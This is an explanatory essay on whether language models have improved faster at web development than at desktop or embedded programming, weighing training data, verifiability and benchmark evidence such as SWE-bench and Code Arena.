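# Why language models have advanced faster at web development than at other kinds of programming

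## The claim and the terms it uses

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large collection of text to predict what comes next. Much of that text is program code, so the models can write programs as well as prose. Programmers first used them to finish single lines. They now also use them as coding agents, which open files, run commands, read the results and try again. How well the models do depends on the kind of software. A common view is that they are best at building websites and worse at writing programs that people install on a computer or that manufacturers put inside cars and washing machines.

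The usual account of this difference combines three claims. The first is that models have improved faster at web development than at desktop or embedded programming. The second is that they did so because the public internet holds an enormous amount of web code to learn from, and because anyone can easily check a web page by opening it in a browser. The third is a prediction that if progress depends more on data and checks than on how hard a task is for a person, AI systems should be strong at some tasks and weak at others that look much the same.

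Each of these can be true without the others. Models could have advanced faster at web development for a different reason, such as the money companies spend on it. The two causes could be real but too weak to produce a gap. AI systems could be uneven across tasks even if web development were a poor example of this unevenness.

Andrew Ng's *Coding Agents Accelerate Some Software Tasks More Than Others* (2026) comes close to the full account. It ranks four kinds of work by how much coding agents speed them up: front end, back end, infrastructure (keeping a large site fast and reliable) and research. Ng puts front-end work first because agents are fluent in its popular languages and can use a browser to examine what they have built. But the ranking omits desktop and embedded software, and it compares how much faster people get their work done rather than how quickly the models have improved.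 Ng also calls the four categories "an extreme simplification".

### One program, built three times

The kinds of software are easiest to tell apart by looking at one small program with a button and a number that goes up by one each time somebody presses the button.

On a web page, this is front-end work. Cloudflare's *What do client side and server side mean?* explains that the front end is the part of a web application that runs in the user's browser, which interprets code written in HTML (the content), CSS (the appearance) and JavaScript (the behaviour). MDN's *Element*, a reference page for web developers, has almost exactly this program. One line of HTML puts the button on the page, and a few lines of JavaScript find it, wait for a click and update the label with the new count. The program runs in a browser, which nearly every computer and phone already has, so nobody has to install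 anything or compile the code (translate it beforehand into the processor's own instructions). MDN lists the click event as available across browsers since July 2015, so the same file works on a laptop and a phone.

This counter loses its count when the user closes the page. To keep the number, or to add up the presses of all visitors, the page has to report each press to a back end, the part of a web application that runs on a server and handles data and accounts. The program then needs a server that stays on, a database to hold the total, and a way to handle two people pressing at the same instant. Ng's own example is a shop, where the front end shows the product descriptions and the back end answers requests for the product data. A mistake in the back end can corrupt a database so that it occasionally returns wrong results, which Ng considers harder to track down than a typical front-end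 bug. "Web development" covers both parts, and a statement about the front end may not hold for the back end.

People install desktop software on their computers, and developers build it with a toolkit, a library of ready-made windows, buttons and menus. Qt is one such toolkit, used mainly with the language C++. A Qt button emits a signal when somebody presses it, and the programmer connects that signal to a slot, a function that runs in response. Qt's *Signals & Slots* introduces the idea with a small counter that can emit a signal whenever its value changes. KDAB's *Signal/Slot Connections*, an example written to demonstrate a debugging tool for Qt, includes the press-counter. Its window has a button and a number display that goes up when the user presses the button.

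Putting that window on someone else's machine takes more than sending a page. The developer first compiles the program for one operating system, which on Windows produces an .exe file. That file uses Qt's code when it runs, so the developer has to ship Qt's libraries with it. For Qt 5.4, an old release, Qt Wiki's *Deploying Windows Applications* lists three Qt libraries, six supporting ones and a plugin that must go in its own subfolder. The package is about 45 megabytes, although the counter's own code would fit on one screen. Qt now supplies a tool that gathers these files automatically, but the program still needs them.

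Embedded software runs on the small processors inside devices and controls physical parts. *RealEmbedBench*, a 2026 set of test tasks for language models, lists cars, industrial control and the Internet of Things as the main areas where it is used. For an embedded version of the press-counter, Arduino's *State Change Detection (Edge Detection) for pushbuttons*, a tutorial for a popular hobbyist board, calls for the board, a push button, a 10,000-ohm resistor, some wire and a breadboard to hold the parts. One leg of the button connects to the 5-volt supply. The other connects to pin 2 of the microcontroller, the chip that runs the program, and also through the resistor to ground. The pin reads high when the button is pressed and low when it isn't.

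This chip has no click event, so the program reads the pin repeatedly, compares each reading with the previous one, and adds one to the count only when the reading changes from low to high. If it counted every high reading, one long press would register as many. The chip also has no screen, so the program sends the count to an attached computer and lights a lamp on every fourth press. The code needs the circuit to run, and it also has to be prepared first. Arduino's *Sketch build process* describes the steps. The Arduino software turns the code into C++, compiles it for the chip, combines it with the standard libraries and produces a single file of bytes. It then sends the file over a USB or serial cable to the board, where a small program already on the chip receives it.

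Whether the program is correct depends partly on the wiring. In another copy of the same example, the button connects pin 2 to ground, so a press should make the pin read low. A program that correctly counts presses on the tutorial's circuit would count releases on this one, though nothing in its code would look wrong.

All three versions can miscount. MDN's page uses the browser's count of consecutive clicks, which resets after a short pause whose length varies between browsers, so a lasting count needs its own variable. KDAB's window contains a deliberate fault. Its second button is meant to renew the connection between signal and slot but adds another connection each time, so a single press of the first button then raises the number by two or more. On the board, the button's metal contacts often open and close several times during one press, as Arduino's *Debounce on a Pushbutton* explains,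 so the program has to check twice within a short time to be sure the button was pressed. Physical faults like this do not show up on a developer's screen, which is one reason embedded work is hard to test.

### Learning from existing code and learning from attempts

The two causes in the usual account belong to different stages of a model's training. Abundant web code matters most in pretraining, the first stage, when the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment in a huge body of text and code. The training procedure adjusts the model to make the fragment that actually comes next more likely. This process doesn't test whether the code works. The model learns what programmers tend to write, and it learns best what they have written most often. Its training data will include countless web pages with buttons that respond to a click, but may include none of the code inside a particular factory's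 controller if the owner has kept that code private.

Some mistakes show how models depend on examples. *Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering* (Gu et al., 2025) cites earlier work on Hazel, a language with little public code, in which models mistakenly used grammar and functions from the better-known languages OCaml and Elm. In an interview for Brodsky's *AI can write code, but can it beat software engineers?*, Alex Gu said that such work depends on extrapolating to unfamiliar material, which is often harder than producing code close to the training examples.

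Reinforcement learning comes later and does not need finished programs to copy. The model attempts a task, a procedure scores the attempt, and training adjusts the model towards the attempts that scored well. The score is called the reward. The procedure is called a check, which means anything used to determine whether a program does what somebody asked for, such as a test, a simulator, or a judge who looks at the result.

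Andrej Karpathy, a computer scientist and a founding member of OpenAI, describes this stage as practice (quoted in Willison, 2025). To practise, the model must be able to start again from scratch, make a great many attempts, and get an automatic reward for each. The web press-counter meets these requirements easily, because a script can load the page, click three times, award a point if the label shows 3, and reload. With a real microcontroller, a person or a machine has to press the button. Practice environments also take effort to build, and Epoch AI, a research group, describes a growing number of startups that specialise in them, for software engineering, computer use, mathematics and finance.

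An easy way to check a model's work can help both during training and afterwards, and arguments about web development often confuse the two. During training, the check supplies the reward that improves the model. Later, when an agent is working on somebody's website, it can look in the browser to see what it got wrong, and so get further without any change to the model. Karpathy's argument is about training, while Ng's remark about agents operating a browser is about this later use.

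### Level and rate

Level is how good a model is at a task now, and rate is how quickly models have improved at it. The two are easy to confuse because when models do well in a domain today, it looks as if they have improved a lot there.

Suppose someone has two benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, one for web development and one for embedded programming. They test the best model available at the start of a year on both, then do the same with the best model available at the end. The score is pass@1, the share of tasks a model solves on its first attempt.

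| Kind of task | Start of year | End of year | Gain | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 70% | 85% | 15 points | one half |
| Embedded | 20% | 40% | 20 points | one quarter |

Web development has the higher level at both dates but the lower rate, with a gain of 15 points against 20. Someone who tried the models only in December would see a lead of 45 points and might well conclude that web development had advanced faster, even though the lead had shrunk from 50.

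Measured by the share of failures removed, shown in the last column, models did improve faster on the web tasks. Failures there fell from 30 in a hundred to 15, a cut of half, while failures on the embedded tasks fell from 80 to 60, a cut of a quarter. Counting points gained and counting failures removed are both valid. A score of 85% has only 15 points left to gain, so a comparison in points favours whichever domain started low, while a comparison by failures removed makes small gains near 100% look large.

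The claim about pace needs scores from at least two dates, on tasks of similar difficulty, and a stated way of measuring the gain. Even a single set of scores has been hard to find for embedded software. *RealEmbedBench* (2026), which has 5,142 samples, attributes the poor state of knowledge to a lack of dedicated benchmarks. Ng says that front-end teams now face demands to build products dramatically faster than a year ago, while expectations of research teams have changed much less. This is one manager's experience of teams and includes no measurement of models.

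The distinction also matters when explaining the causes. Public web code was already plentiful when the first code-writing models appeared, so its abundance more easily explains why models started out better at web development than why the gap would keep widening. Larger models may, however, learn more from the same code.

### Five positions

Some doubt that the lead is as large as it looks. O'Flynn (2026), in *The Tireless Intern*, presents agents as a way to speed up embedded work too, and Viscomi (2026), in *Why Your Coding Agent Still Writes 2019 Web Code*, faults them for writing hundreds of lines of outdated JavaScript where the browser can now do the job itself. People who credit training data can cite an example from Lawson (2026), in *The asteroid currently hitting frontend web development*. The software company Cursor moved its code to React, a very common JavaScript library for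 building pages, because "the agents know React". Karpathy mainly credits verification, saying that tasks with verifiable results progress rapidly while many others lag, which makes the frontier of progress "jagged". Those who point to commercial demand argue that AI companies train their models hardest on work that many customers will pay for, and that much of this work is web development. Finally, web tasks may be easier, though one commenter on Lawson's post ranks the front end as harder for AI than the back end, because a page has to suit many screen sizes and look good to people.

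Someone who accepts that the lead exists can combine several of these explanations. In a 2026 talk, according to dsebastien's notes, Karpathy treated capability as roughly the product of four things: verifiability, the attention a task gets in training, data coverage and economic value. The multiplication is surely loose, but unlike a list, it implies that if one factor is close to zero, the others cannot make up for it. For example, a large amount of public code would do little for a kind of software whose results nobody can check.

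## Whether web development has advanced faster

Four of these five positions are based on the assumption that language models have advanced faster at web development, and differ on why. The case for doubting this is stronger than the examples above suggest. In a single test covering web, desktop and device programming, the models did worst on the web tasks.

### The test that put web development last

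*Top General Performance = Top Domain Performance?* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the test under the name DomainCodeBench. It has 200 tasks in each of 12 domains. To make a task, the researchers took a function (a named piece of code that does one job) from a popular project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Annotators wrote a new description of what the function does, and the model had to write the code from this description and the function's opening line.

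GPT-4 scored 34.45 out of 100 on web tasks, its lowest result in any of the 12 domains, compared with 43.15 on desktop applications and 39.46 on the Internet of Things (devices that communicate over a network). The other nine models, all with openly available weights, also did worse on web tasks than on desktop or Internet-of-Things tasks. Web was the worst domain for seven of the ten models. On average, the ten models scored 33.9 on web, 41.0 on desktop and 39.3 on Internet-of-Things tasks.

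The models could not see the rest of each function's project, on which web functions may depend heavily. This missing context contributed to nearly all the failures that the researchers examined by hand, but it does not explain why the web came last. When Zheng and colleagues supplied similar code from the same project, along with the code that each function relied on, all nine open models improved more on desktop tasks than on web tasks. For DeepSeekCoder-33B, the best of the nine, the gap between desktop and web tasks grew from about 7 points to 11.

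The scoring is a more serious problem, because nobody ran the code. The researchers judged that each domain would need its own complicated setup and that running 2,400 tasks would cost too much. They used CodeBLEU instead, a measure that compares a model's code with a reference, in this case the function that the project's own programmers had written. In its usual form it averages four comparisons:

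CodeBLEU = ¼ (word match) + ¼ (weighted word match) + ¼ (syntax match) + ¼ (data-flow match)

Word match counts the short sequences of words and symbols that the two versions share. Weighted word match counts the programming language's keywords more heavily. Syntax match compares how the parts of the code are nested, and data-flow match compares which values feed into which variables.

The press-counter shows how this scoring can go wrong. Suppose the reference keeps the count in a variable, adds one at each press and writes the result on the label. A model might instead write a program that reads the number off the label, adds one and writes it back. That program works, but it scores badly because it shares few words with the reference and its data flows differently. If another model copied the reference but put a minus sign in place of the plus, its program would count downwards and still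 score close to 100.

A low score therefore means that the model wrote something unlike the original, which may or may not be wrong. This matters when comparing domains because some kinds of code leave the programmer more choice than others. In *SWE-bench Multimodal*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) observe that JavaScript projects vary widely in structure because the language allows several styles of programming. If a typical web function can reasonably be written in ten ways and a typical desktop function in three, a model equally good at both will get a lower score on the web. DomainCodeBench cannot show how much of the seven-point gap comes from this difference in choice. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that CodeBLEU does not fully capture whether code runs or passes its tests.

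The domain labels also describe their tasks only loosely. The web tasks mix front-end libraries such as React with back-end ones such as Django. The desktop tasks include some for Electron, a toolkit for building desktop programs with HTML, CSS and JavaScript. The Internet-of-Things tasks cover Amazon's and Google's cloud services for connected devices as well as Arduino boards.

The models are also old. The GPT-4 version dates from January 2024, and all ten models predate most of the reinforcement learning and browser use that supposedly put web development ahead. They wrote each function in one attempt, without running it or looking at the result. If web development really was the weakest domain in early 2024 and is the strongest now, it must have advanced faster than the rest, so the finding can even support the claim of faster progress.

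DomainCodeBench allows one rough comparison over time. StarCoder and its successor, StarCoder2, both come in a version with about 15 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The score rose from the first to the second by 3.4 points on web tasks, 2.6 on Internet-of-Things tasks and 2.0 on desktop tasks, but by 4.9 on robotics tasks, which also involve physical devices. I would put little weight on any of these differences, because they come from a single pair of models and a measure that never runs the code.

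### Nearly identical scores from LoCoBench

Newer models scored more evenly across kinds of programming. *LoCoBench* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 of them, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 8,000 tasks that require reading large amounts of code. Its score combines 17 measures and runs from 0 to 5. GPT-5 scored 2.258 on web applications, 2.315 on desktop applications and 2.286 on embedded systems. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 2.319, 2.324 and 2.302. Twelve of the 13 models scored lower on web than on desktop applications, but the widest gap was 0.057 points, for GPT-5.

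The success rates cannot show that models are about equally good at all three domains, because every model scores between 99.5% and 100% in each one. These rates can hardly mean that the models solved the tasks, since the models' overall scores are less than half the maximum. They may count only whether a model completed an answer. An appendix to the same paper gives GPT-4o a success rate of 84.7% on the easiest tasks and 41.2% on the hardest, while the main results give it 100%.

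The part of the score that should reflect whether code works is no more informative. All 13 models score 0.199 or 0.200 on unit tests, which are small automatic tests of single pieces of a program. It is also unclear what the embedded tasks were. The results have a column for embedded software, but Qiu and colleagues generated 1,000 artificial projects of 36 kinds, and none of those kinds is embedded software.

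LoCoBench shows larger differences between programming languages. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 2.268 in JavaScript and 2.064 in C, a common language for embedded work. That gap is several times as wide as any between the three domains, and it suggests an advantage for web development. But the model scored even higher in Python, at 2.788, and the doubts about the scoring apply here too.

### Fixing bugs in Python and JavaScript

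Benchmarks that run the model's code give firmer evidence. The best known is SWE-bench, a family built from real GitHub projects. The model receives a project and a written report of a bug or missing feature, and has to change the code to address it. The scorer then runs tests that failed before the programmers' own fix and should now pass, and tests that already passed and should still pass.

SWE-bench Verified has 500 such tasks, all in Python, that human engineers confirmed were solvable. SWE-bench Multimodal has 619 tasks from 17 JavaScript libraries for web interfaces, diagrams, charts and maps. Each task includes an image or video, such as a screenshot of a broken layout, and annotators judged the images necessary in 83.5% of the tasks they examined. These tasks involve repairing the libraries that websites use rather than building new pages.

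Models are close to perfect on the Python tasks. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.00% on 1 September 2026, and the company no longer runs the test on new models because scores have so little room to improve. Scores on the JavaScript tasks are much lower. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, that model solved 93.9% of Verified and 59.0% of Multimodal in April. This supports the doubters better than DomainCodeBench does, because the model is recent and its code was run.

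Part of the gap comes from task length. For both benchmarks, people estimated how long each task would take a developer, and Vals AI breaks down its Verified results by these estimates. The last column below gives the results for Claude Opus 4.6, the model that Anthropic compares with Mythos Preview.

| Estimated time | Share of Verified | Share of Multimodal | Opus 4.6 on Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
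| Under 15 minutes | 39% | 13% | 90% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 52% | 43% | 75% |
| 1 to 4 hours | 8% | 38% | 43% |
| Over 4 hours | 1% | 6% | 33% |

If Verified had the same mix of task lengths as Multimodal, Opus 4.6 would score about 62% on it instead of 78%. It scored 27.1% on Multimodal, so longer tasks account for roughly 16 of the 51 points between the two tests, leaving 35 unexplained. These figures are approximate because different people estimated the task lengths for each test and Verified has just three tasks in the longest group.

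Another part comes from the harness, the software around a model that lets it open files, run commands and submit an answer. Vals AI ran GPT-5.5 on Verified with three harnesses and got scores of 82.6%, 76.4% and 76.2%. Harnesses mattered even more when Multimodal was new. Yang and colleagues found that several leading systems relied on tools that could read only Python. One of them, Agentless, solved none of the practice tasks until the researchers wrote a JavaScript reader for it. Some of the progress on Multimodal since 2024 must therefore come from replacing such tools rather than from better models.

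The tests may also reject good answers. In 69 of the Multimodal tasks, the scorer compares screenshots of the page pixel by pixel, so a correct fix that draws a line slightly to one side could fail. Yang and colleagues removed 24 tasks they found impossible, but they may have missed others. A score of 97% on Verified proves that nearly every task there has a solution the tests accept, but there is no such proof for Multimodal.

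### One improvement measured three ways

The scores so far show how well models perform, but not how fast they have improved. Anthropic's system card gives results for two successive models, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, on four versions of SWE-bench, which can be compared to measure improvement. Pro has harder tasks from actively maintained projects, and Multilingual covers nine programming languages. The table's last three columns are calculated from the scores.

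| Benchmark | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Points gained | Failures removed | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal | 27.1% | 59.0% | 31.9 | 44% | 1.35 |
| Verified | 80.8% | 93.9% | 13.1 | 68% | 1.30 |
| Pro | 53.4% | 77.8% | 24.4 | 52% | 1.12 |
| Multilingual | 77.8% | 87.3% | 9.5 | 43% | 0.67 |

Scores on the visual JavaScript tasks rose by more than twice as many percentage points as scores on the Python tasks in Verified. However, the share of failures removed was larger for the Python tasks, and the two gains were almost equal in log-odds.

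The odds of success are the number of successes for each failure. On Verified, Opus 4.6 had 80.8 successes for every 19.2 failures, or odds of 4.2. Mythos Preview had odds of 15.4, 3.7 times as high. On Multimodal, the odds rose by a factor of 3.9, from 0.37 to 1.44. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so multiplying the odds by 3.7 adds about 1.3 to the log-odds, whatever the starting odds.

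In a common statistical model of tests, the log-odds of solving a task equal the solver's ability minus the task's difficulty. A given gain in ability therefore adds the same amount to the log-odds on every task, which makes log-odds useful for comparing progress on a hard test with progress on an easy one. The gain is exactly equal for single tasks but only approximately equal for averages over many.

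The difference between 1.35 and 1.30 is too small to be meaningful. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview on Multimodal five times and got results from 56.4% to 61.4%, which would put the gain anywhere from about 1.25 to 1.45. The company also used an internal harness for this test and refers readers to an older system card for how it evaluated Opus 4.6, so the two scores may not come from the same setup. If a tenth of Multimodal's tasks had no acceptable solution, the gain would be about 1.49.

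Models may also have seen some of the answers during training, since the tasks come from public projects. Anthropic checked Verified, Pro and Multilingual for solutions that its models might have memorised. Removing the suspicious tasks narrowed Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points, so memorisation does not explain the improvement on those three. The check did not include Multimodal.

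A comparison over a longer period favours Python. When Yang and colleagues published Multimodal in 2024, the best system solved 12% of it, while the best result on SWE-bench Lite, a small set of Python tasks, was 43%. Between those results and Mythos Preview's, the JavaScript score rose by 47 points (2.4 in log-odds) and the Python score by 51 points (3.0). The Python gain is somewhat inflated because it is measured from Lite to Verified, which leaves out tasks that engineers considered unsolvable. Even so, the comparison provides no evidence that models have improved faster at repairing front-end code than at repairing Python.

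Such comparisons will become harder to make. In scores collected by R&D World (2026), Anthropic's next large model, Mythos 5, reached 95.5% on Verified in June, only 1.6 points above Mythos Preview. Scores on Verified can now rise by at most 4.5 points, so any comparison in points will favour Multimodal.

SWE-bench also doesn't settle whether language models have advanced faster at web development than at other kinds of programming. Its Python projects include several widely used back-end libraries, so some of the work it compares with front-end work is also web development. It has no separate score for desktop or embedded software.

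### Ratings from public votes

People who think models have advanced faster at web development can point to Code Arena, a site where a user requests a web page or application, two models each build one, and the user votes for the better result. On 19 June 2026, the web ranking from Arena (2026), the company that runs the site, covered 90 models and 391,241 votes. Claude Fable 5 led with a rating of 1654. Among the models that Arena highlighted for their price, the next highest was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, with 1593.

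The ratings come from the Bradley-Terry model, a method for turning the results of many paired contests into a single scale. It gives each competitor a number and assumes that the chance of winning depends only on the difference between two numbers. On the scale that Arena uses, which is also the scale of chess ratings, the chance that model A beats model B is:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

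The scale is another form of log-odds, and a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Fable 5 was 61 points ahead of GLM-5.2. Dividing −61 by 400 gives −0.1525, and 10 to that power is about 0.70, so Fable 5 should win 1/1.70 of their contests, or 59%. That lead is modest, since GLM-5.2 should win about two votes in five. Fable 5 should win 93% of the time against Granite 4.1 8B, which had the lowest rating of the highlighted models, 1201.

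Newer models have risen to the top of the ranking, and users' requests have become more demanding. Arena reports that early requests were often for a single HTML file or a small component, whereas people now ask for multi-file React applications, dashboards and browser games. When Arena introduced separate rankings for seven kinds of web task, Claude Opus 4.7 was strong in all of them. By June the newer Fable 5 was in the lead. This is good evidence that models have become better at web development.

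The leaderboard cannot show that language models have improved more at web development than at other kinds of programming, because every task on it is a web task. Even "Build a Windows 95 desktop" is a request for a web page that imitates an old operating system. The ratings also have no fixed zero. Adding 500 to all of them would leave every predicted result the same, so a rating of 1654 measures only how often voters prefer a model's pages to those by the other models on the board, not how good the pages are.

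A second leaderboard for desktop programs would not settle the matter either, because equal gains in rating can reflect very unequal gains in ability. If the top rating on each leaderboard rose 100 points over a year, voters would prefer the new best model to the old one 64% of the time in both domains. But on the web they might be choosing the more attractive of two working pages, while on the desktop they might be choosing a program that runs over one that crashes.

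### The missing test

Measuring the pace directly would require setting comparable tasks for the web, the desktop and embedded devices, then running the programs that several generations of models write for them. The press-counter could be one of the tasks. A script would click the button on the page and in the desktop window, and a simulator or a real board would supply the presses for the embedded version. All three versions would have to count correctly, even when the presses come quickly. The tasks should take a skilled developer about the same time in each domain, the harness would have to stay the same, and the first models tested would have to fail often enough to leave room for improvement.

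Existing work covers only parts of this question. *RealEmbedBench* tests only embedded programming, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has compared the pace of progress across other domains. AI developers use different categories in their own reports. Anthropic, for example, says that Claude Opus 5 improved most over Opus 4.8 in agentic coding, computer use and long professional tasks, but agentic coding could involve any of the three kinds of software.

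The gap in the evidence probably exists because some programs are hard to check. Zheng and colleagues had tasks from all three domains but gave up running the code because the setups were too complicated. If desktop and embedded programs are harder to check, they are harder to use in both benchmarks and training, so progress is hardest to measure in the domains where models may be falling behind.

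## The explanation from training data

The usual explanation for language models' faster progress in web development is the amount of web code in their pretraining data. A model predicts a pattern better when the pattern appears more often in that data and in more varied programs. Web code is plentiful and public, while much embedded and industrial code is private, rare, or specific to one manufacturer's chips.

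There is good evidence for the first step. For *The Stack*, Kocetkov, Li and colleagues (2022) collected code from GitHub and trained small models on different selections of the Python files. Models trained on code under all licences did much better than models limited to licences that allow nearly free reuse, so quantity helped. But extra copies of the same program, such as a press-counter, add little, since removing near-duplicate files improved the results in every experiment even though it left less to learn from.

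Most code of every kind is private. Panto, a software vendor, repeats a GitHub figure that 81.5% of contributions in 2025 went to private repositories (a repository is the folder that holds a project's files). A company can also keep a website's back end private, but it has to send the front end's HTML, CSS and JavaScript to every visitor's browser, where anyone can read them.

Embedded code also differs between manufacturers. On an Arduino board, the function digitalRead reads the pin a button is connected to. In the library that STMicroelectronics supplies for its own chips, the function is HAL_GPIO_ReadPin, and the program must first switch on the clock for that group of pins. A model learns only part of what it needs for one chip from examples for the other, whereas a click on a web page has the same name in every browser. Alex Gu told Brodsky that models struggle more with specialised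 libraries because those libraries rarely appear in training data.

### What happens to a crawled page

The web contains an enormous amount of front-end code, because every website sends its front end to the visitor's browser, but most of that code never reaches the model. Developers usually train models on text that a program called an extractor has pulled out of each page. The extractor is meant to keep what a person would read and drop the rest. From the press-counter page, it would keep the words on the button but discard the tag that creates the button and the script that counts the presses.

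According to *Beyond a Single Extractor* (2026), the leading open datasets are usually built by applying one extractor with fixed rules to all of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In the paper's comparison, 61% of pages were kept with only one of the extractors, and performance on tasks involving tables and code depended heavily on which extractor had prepared the text.

Some code survives, mainly the examples that tutorials display for people to read, but it is often damaged. *AICC* (2025) compared extracted code examples with the originals, on a scale where 1 means identical. Two common extractors, Trafilatura and Resiliparse, scored 0.13 and 0.06, while a newer one based on a language model scored 0.91. Trafilatura often removed the indentation, and Resiliparse often lost the marks that separate code from the surrounding text. This damage affects all programming languages, probably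 Python most, because indentation is part of its grammar. Crawled text therefore gives web code much less of an advantage than one would expect from the number of websites.

### How much code there is in each language

Models also learn from code files taken directly from public repositories. The leading AI companies do not publish what their models learn from, so the best figures come from open collections. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey, calls The Stack v2 the current industry standard. Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024) describe in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* how they built the collection and which parts they used to train StarCoder2-15B.

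The table gives the size of the code in gigabytes. The second and third columns exclude near-duplicates. The second covers only permissively licensed code, while the third includes files without any licence.

| Language | First version, all licences | First version, filtered | Second version | Used for StarCoder2-15B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTML | 9,491 | 279 | 2,420 | 99 |
| CSS | 1,041 | 36 | 162 | 8 |
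| JavaScript | 5,820 | 221 | 1,115 | 200 |
| TypeScript | 4,145 | 120 | 61 | 49 |
| Python | 738 | 80 | 233 | 192 |
| C | 1,461 | 73 | 202 | 115 |
| C++ | 1,107 | 186 | 354 | 211 |

The raw totals fit the usual explanation that models have more web code to learn from. HTML and JavaScript made up just over half of everything that Kocetkov and colleagues collected in 30 languages for the first version of The Stack. The total for TypeScript, a version of JavaScript in which programmers declare what type of data each variable holds, also looks huge. But that figure is doubtful because they identified languages by file extension, and other files, including Qt's translation files, also end in .ts.

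HTML, CSS, JavaScript and TypeScript make up 58% of the second version's code in 32 popular languages, but only 19% of the training data in those languages, as the last column shows. The share of C and C++ is 9% in the full code and 17% in the training data. StarCoder2-15B was therefore trained on nearly as much C and C++ (about 326 gigabytes) as front-end code (about 356 gigabytes).

Lozhkov and colleagues removed much of the web code because it was poor material. They dropped JavaScript and CSS files with very long lines, which excluded minified code, compressed into a few lines so that pages load faster. They kept an HTML file only if visible text made up at least a fifth of it. They then cut JavaScript to 200 gigabytes, to bring it closer to the other major languages, and HTML to about 100. They kept more Markdown, a simple format for documents, because they expected it to contain more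 explanations of code. In all, they left out 96% of the HTML.

One open model from 2024 shows that the amount of public code in a language can be a poor guide to the amount a model is trained on. A single model cannot establish what today's leading companies do, and they may well keep more HTML in their training data.

### Python and C are plentiful too

These totals raise the objection that, if data produced the lead, models should be just as good at anything people write in Python, C or C++. GitHub's figures strengthen this objection. According to It's FOSS's *GitHub’s 2025 Report Reveals Some Surprising Developer Trends*, nearly 80% of new repositories used Python, JavaScript, TypeScript, Java, C++ or C#. Programmers write a great deal of desktop software in the last three.

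More people still write in the web languages than in C or C++. GitHub's *What the fastest-growing tools reveal about how software is being built* reports that TypeScript became the site's most-used language in August 2025, after gaining more than a million contributors in a year. Python came second, gaining about 850,000, and JavaScript third, gaining about 427,000. C++ was in the top ten, but C was not. These figures count people rather than code, and they include private work that models may never be trained on.

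A better reply to the objection is that one language can be used for many kinds of software. C++ is also used for games, databases, browsers and scientific computing, and only some C++ programs open a window with Qt. A model can learn the grammar of C from the code of an operating system, but not how to read a button on a particular chip. CSS is nearly always about the appearance of a page. The published totals divide code by language, so they don't show how many gigabytes concern desktop windows or microcontrollers. The objection refutes the simple claim that models know web languages better because there is more code in them, but models may still have seen too few examples of particular toolkits and devices.

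### How prediction error falls as data grows

Researchers have measured how much a shortage of data matters. They use the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token (a short fragment of text) in code it has not seen. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, describe the loss with this formula:

L(N, D) = (N_c / N)^α_N + (D_c / D)^α_D + L∞

N is the number of parameters in the model and D is the number of tokens it learns from. N_c and D_c are constants fitted to the results. The exponents α_N and α_D set how quickly the loss falls as the model and the data grow. L∞ is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict exactly what a programmer will type next.

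For one mixture of languages, the fitted value of α_D was about 0.69. At that value, doubling the data cuts the middle term by 38%, and ten times the data cuts it by about 80%. If the term starts at 0.400, the first tenfold increase lowers it by 0.318, to 0.082, and the second lowers it by only 0.065, to 0.017. Models should therefore perform much worse with a toolkit that has few public examples, while another million web pages would hardly help a model already trained on a hundred million.

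Code seems to need especially large amounts of data. *Scaling Laws for Code: A More Data-Hungry Regime* (2025) compared code with ordinary text. Models predicted code more accurately overall than text, but they needed much more additional data to reduce the loss on code by a comparable amount.

The effect of data also varies between programming languages. Yang, Guo and colleagues trained 420 models of up to 3.1 billion parameters, each on a single language. Python had the largest exponents, so it gained the most from more data and larger models, while Rust, a strict compiled language, had notably smaller ones. The remaining loss L∞ was lowest for C#, followed by Java and Rust, then Go, TypeScript, JavaScript and Python. Strict languages leave the programmer fewer choices, which makes the next token easier to predict.

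The study's result for Rust partly undermines the explanation from training data. If models can learn a strict compiled language from fewer examples, having fewer examples should do less harm in such languages. But the study did not include HTML and CSS, or C and C++, the main languages for embedded work. C is compiled like Rust but much less strict, so the result may not apply to it.

In another experiment, the researchers trained larger models on matching programs in all seven languages, which removes much of the difference in data. They tested these models on MultiPL-E, a benchmark of short functions. A model with 7 billion parameters solved 36% of the tasks in JavaScript, 40% in TypeScript, 34% in Python and 37% in C#, a common language for Windows desktop programs. It solved only 15% in Java, but this rose to 32% when each program appeared next to its translation during training. With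 similar data, the web languages had little or no advantage over C#. This fits the explanation from training data, though the benchmark doesn't test building web pages or desktop interfaces.

### Learning from related languages

A shortage of examples in one language matters less if a model can use what it has learned from another. Yang, Guo and colleagues tested this by training each model on 64 billion tokens of one language, then on either the same tokens again or 64 billion tokens of a second language. For six of the seven languages, any second language worked better than repetition. Java gained the most, with its loss falling about 20%, from 0.903 to 0.718, when C# replaced the repeated code. JavaScript's loss fell by nearly 5% with TypeScript. The exception was Python, which did slightly worse with every second language except Java.

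The same happens with languages that have much less public code. *Beyond Language Boundaries* (2025) trained an existing model further on Java or Python, which improved its work in Kotlin, Haskell, Swift and AppleScript. The paper recommends training on the common language most closely related to the rare one. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) tested describing code rather than writing it, and found that a model trained on Python and Java and then a small amount of Ruby described Ruby code better than one trained on Ruby alone.

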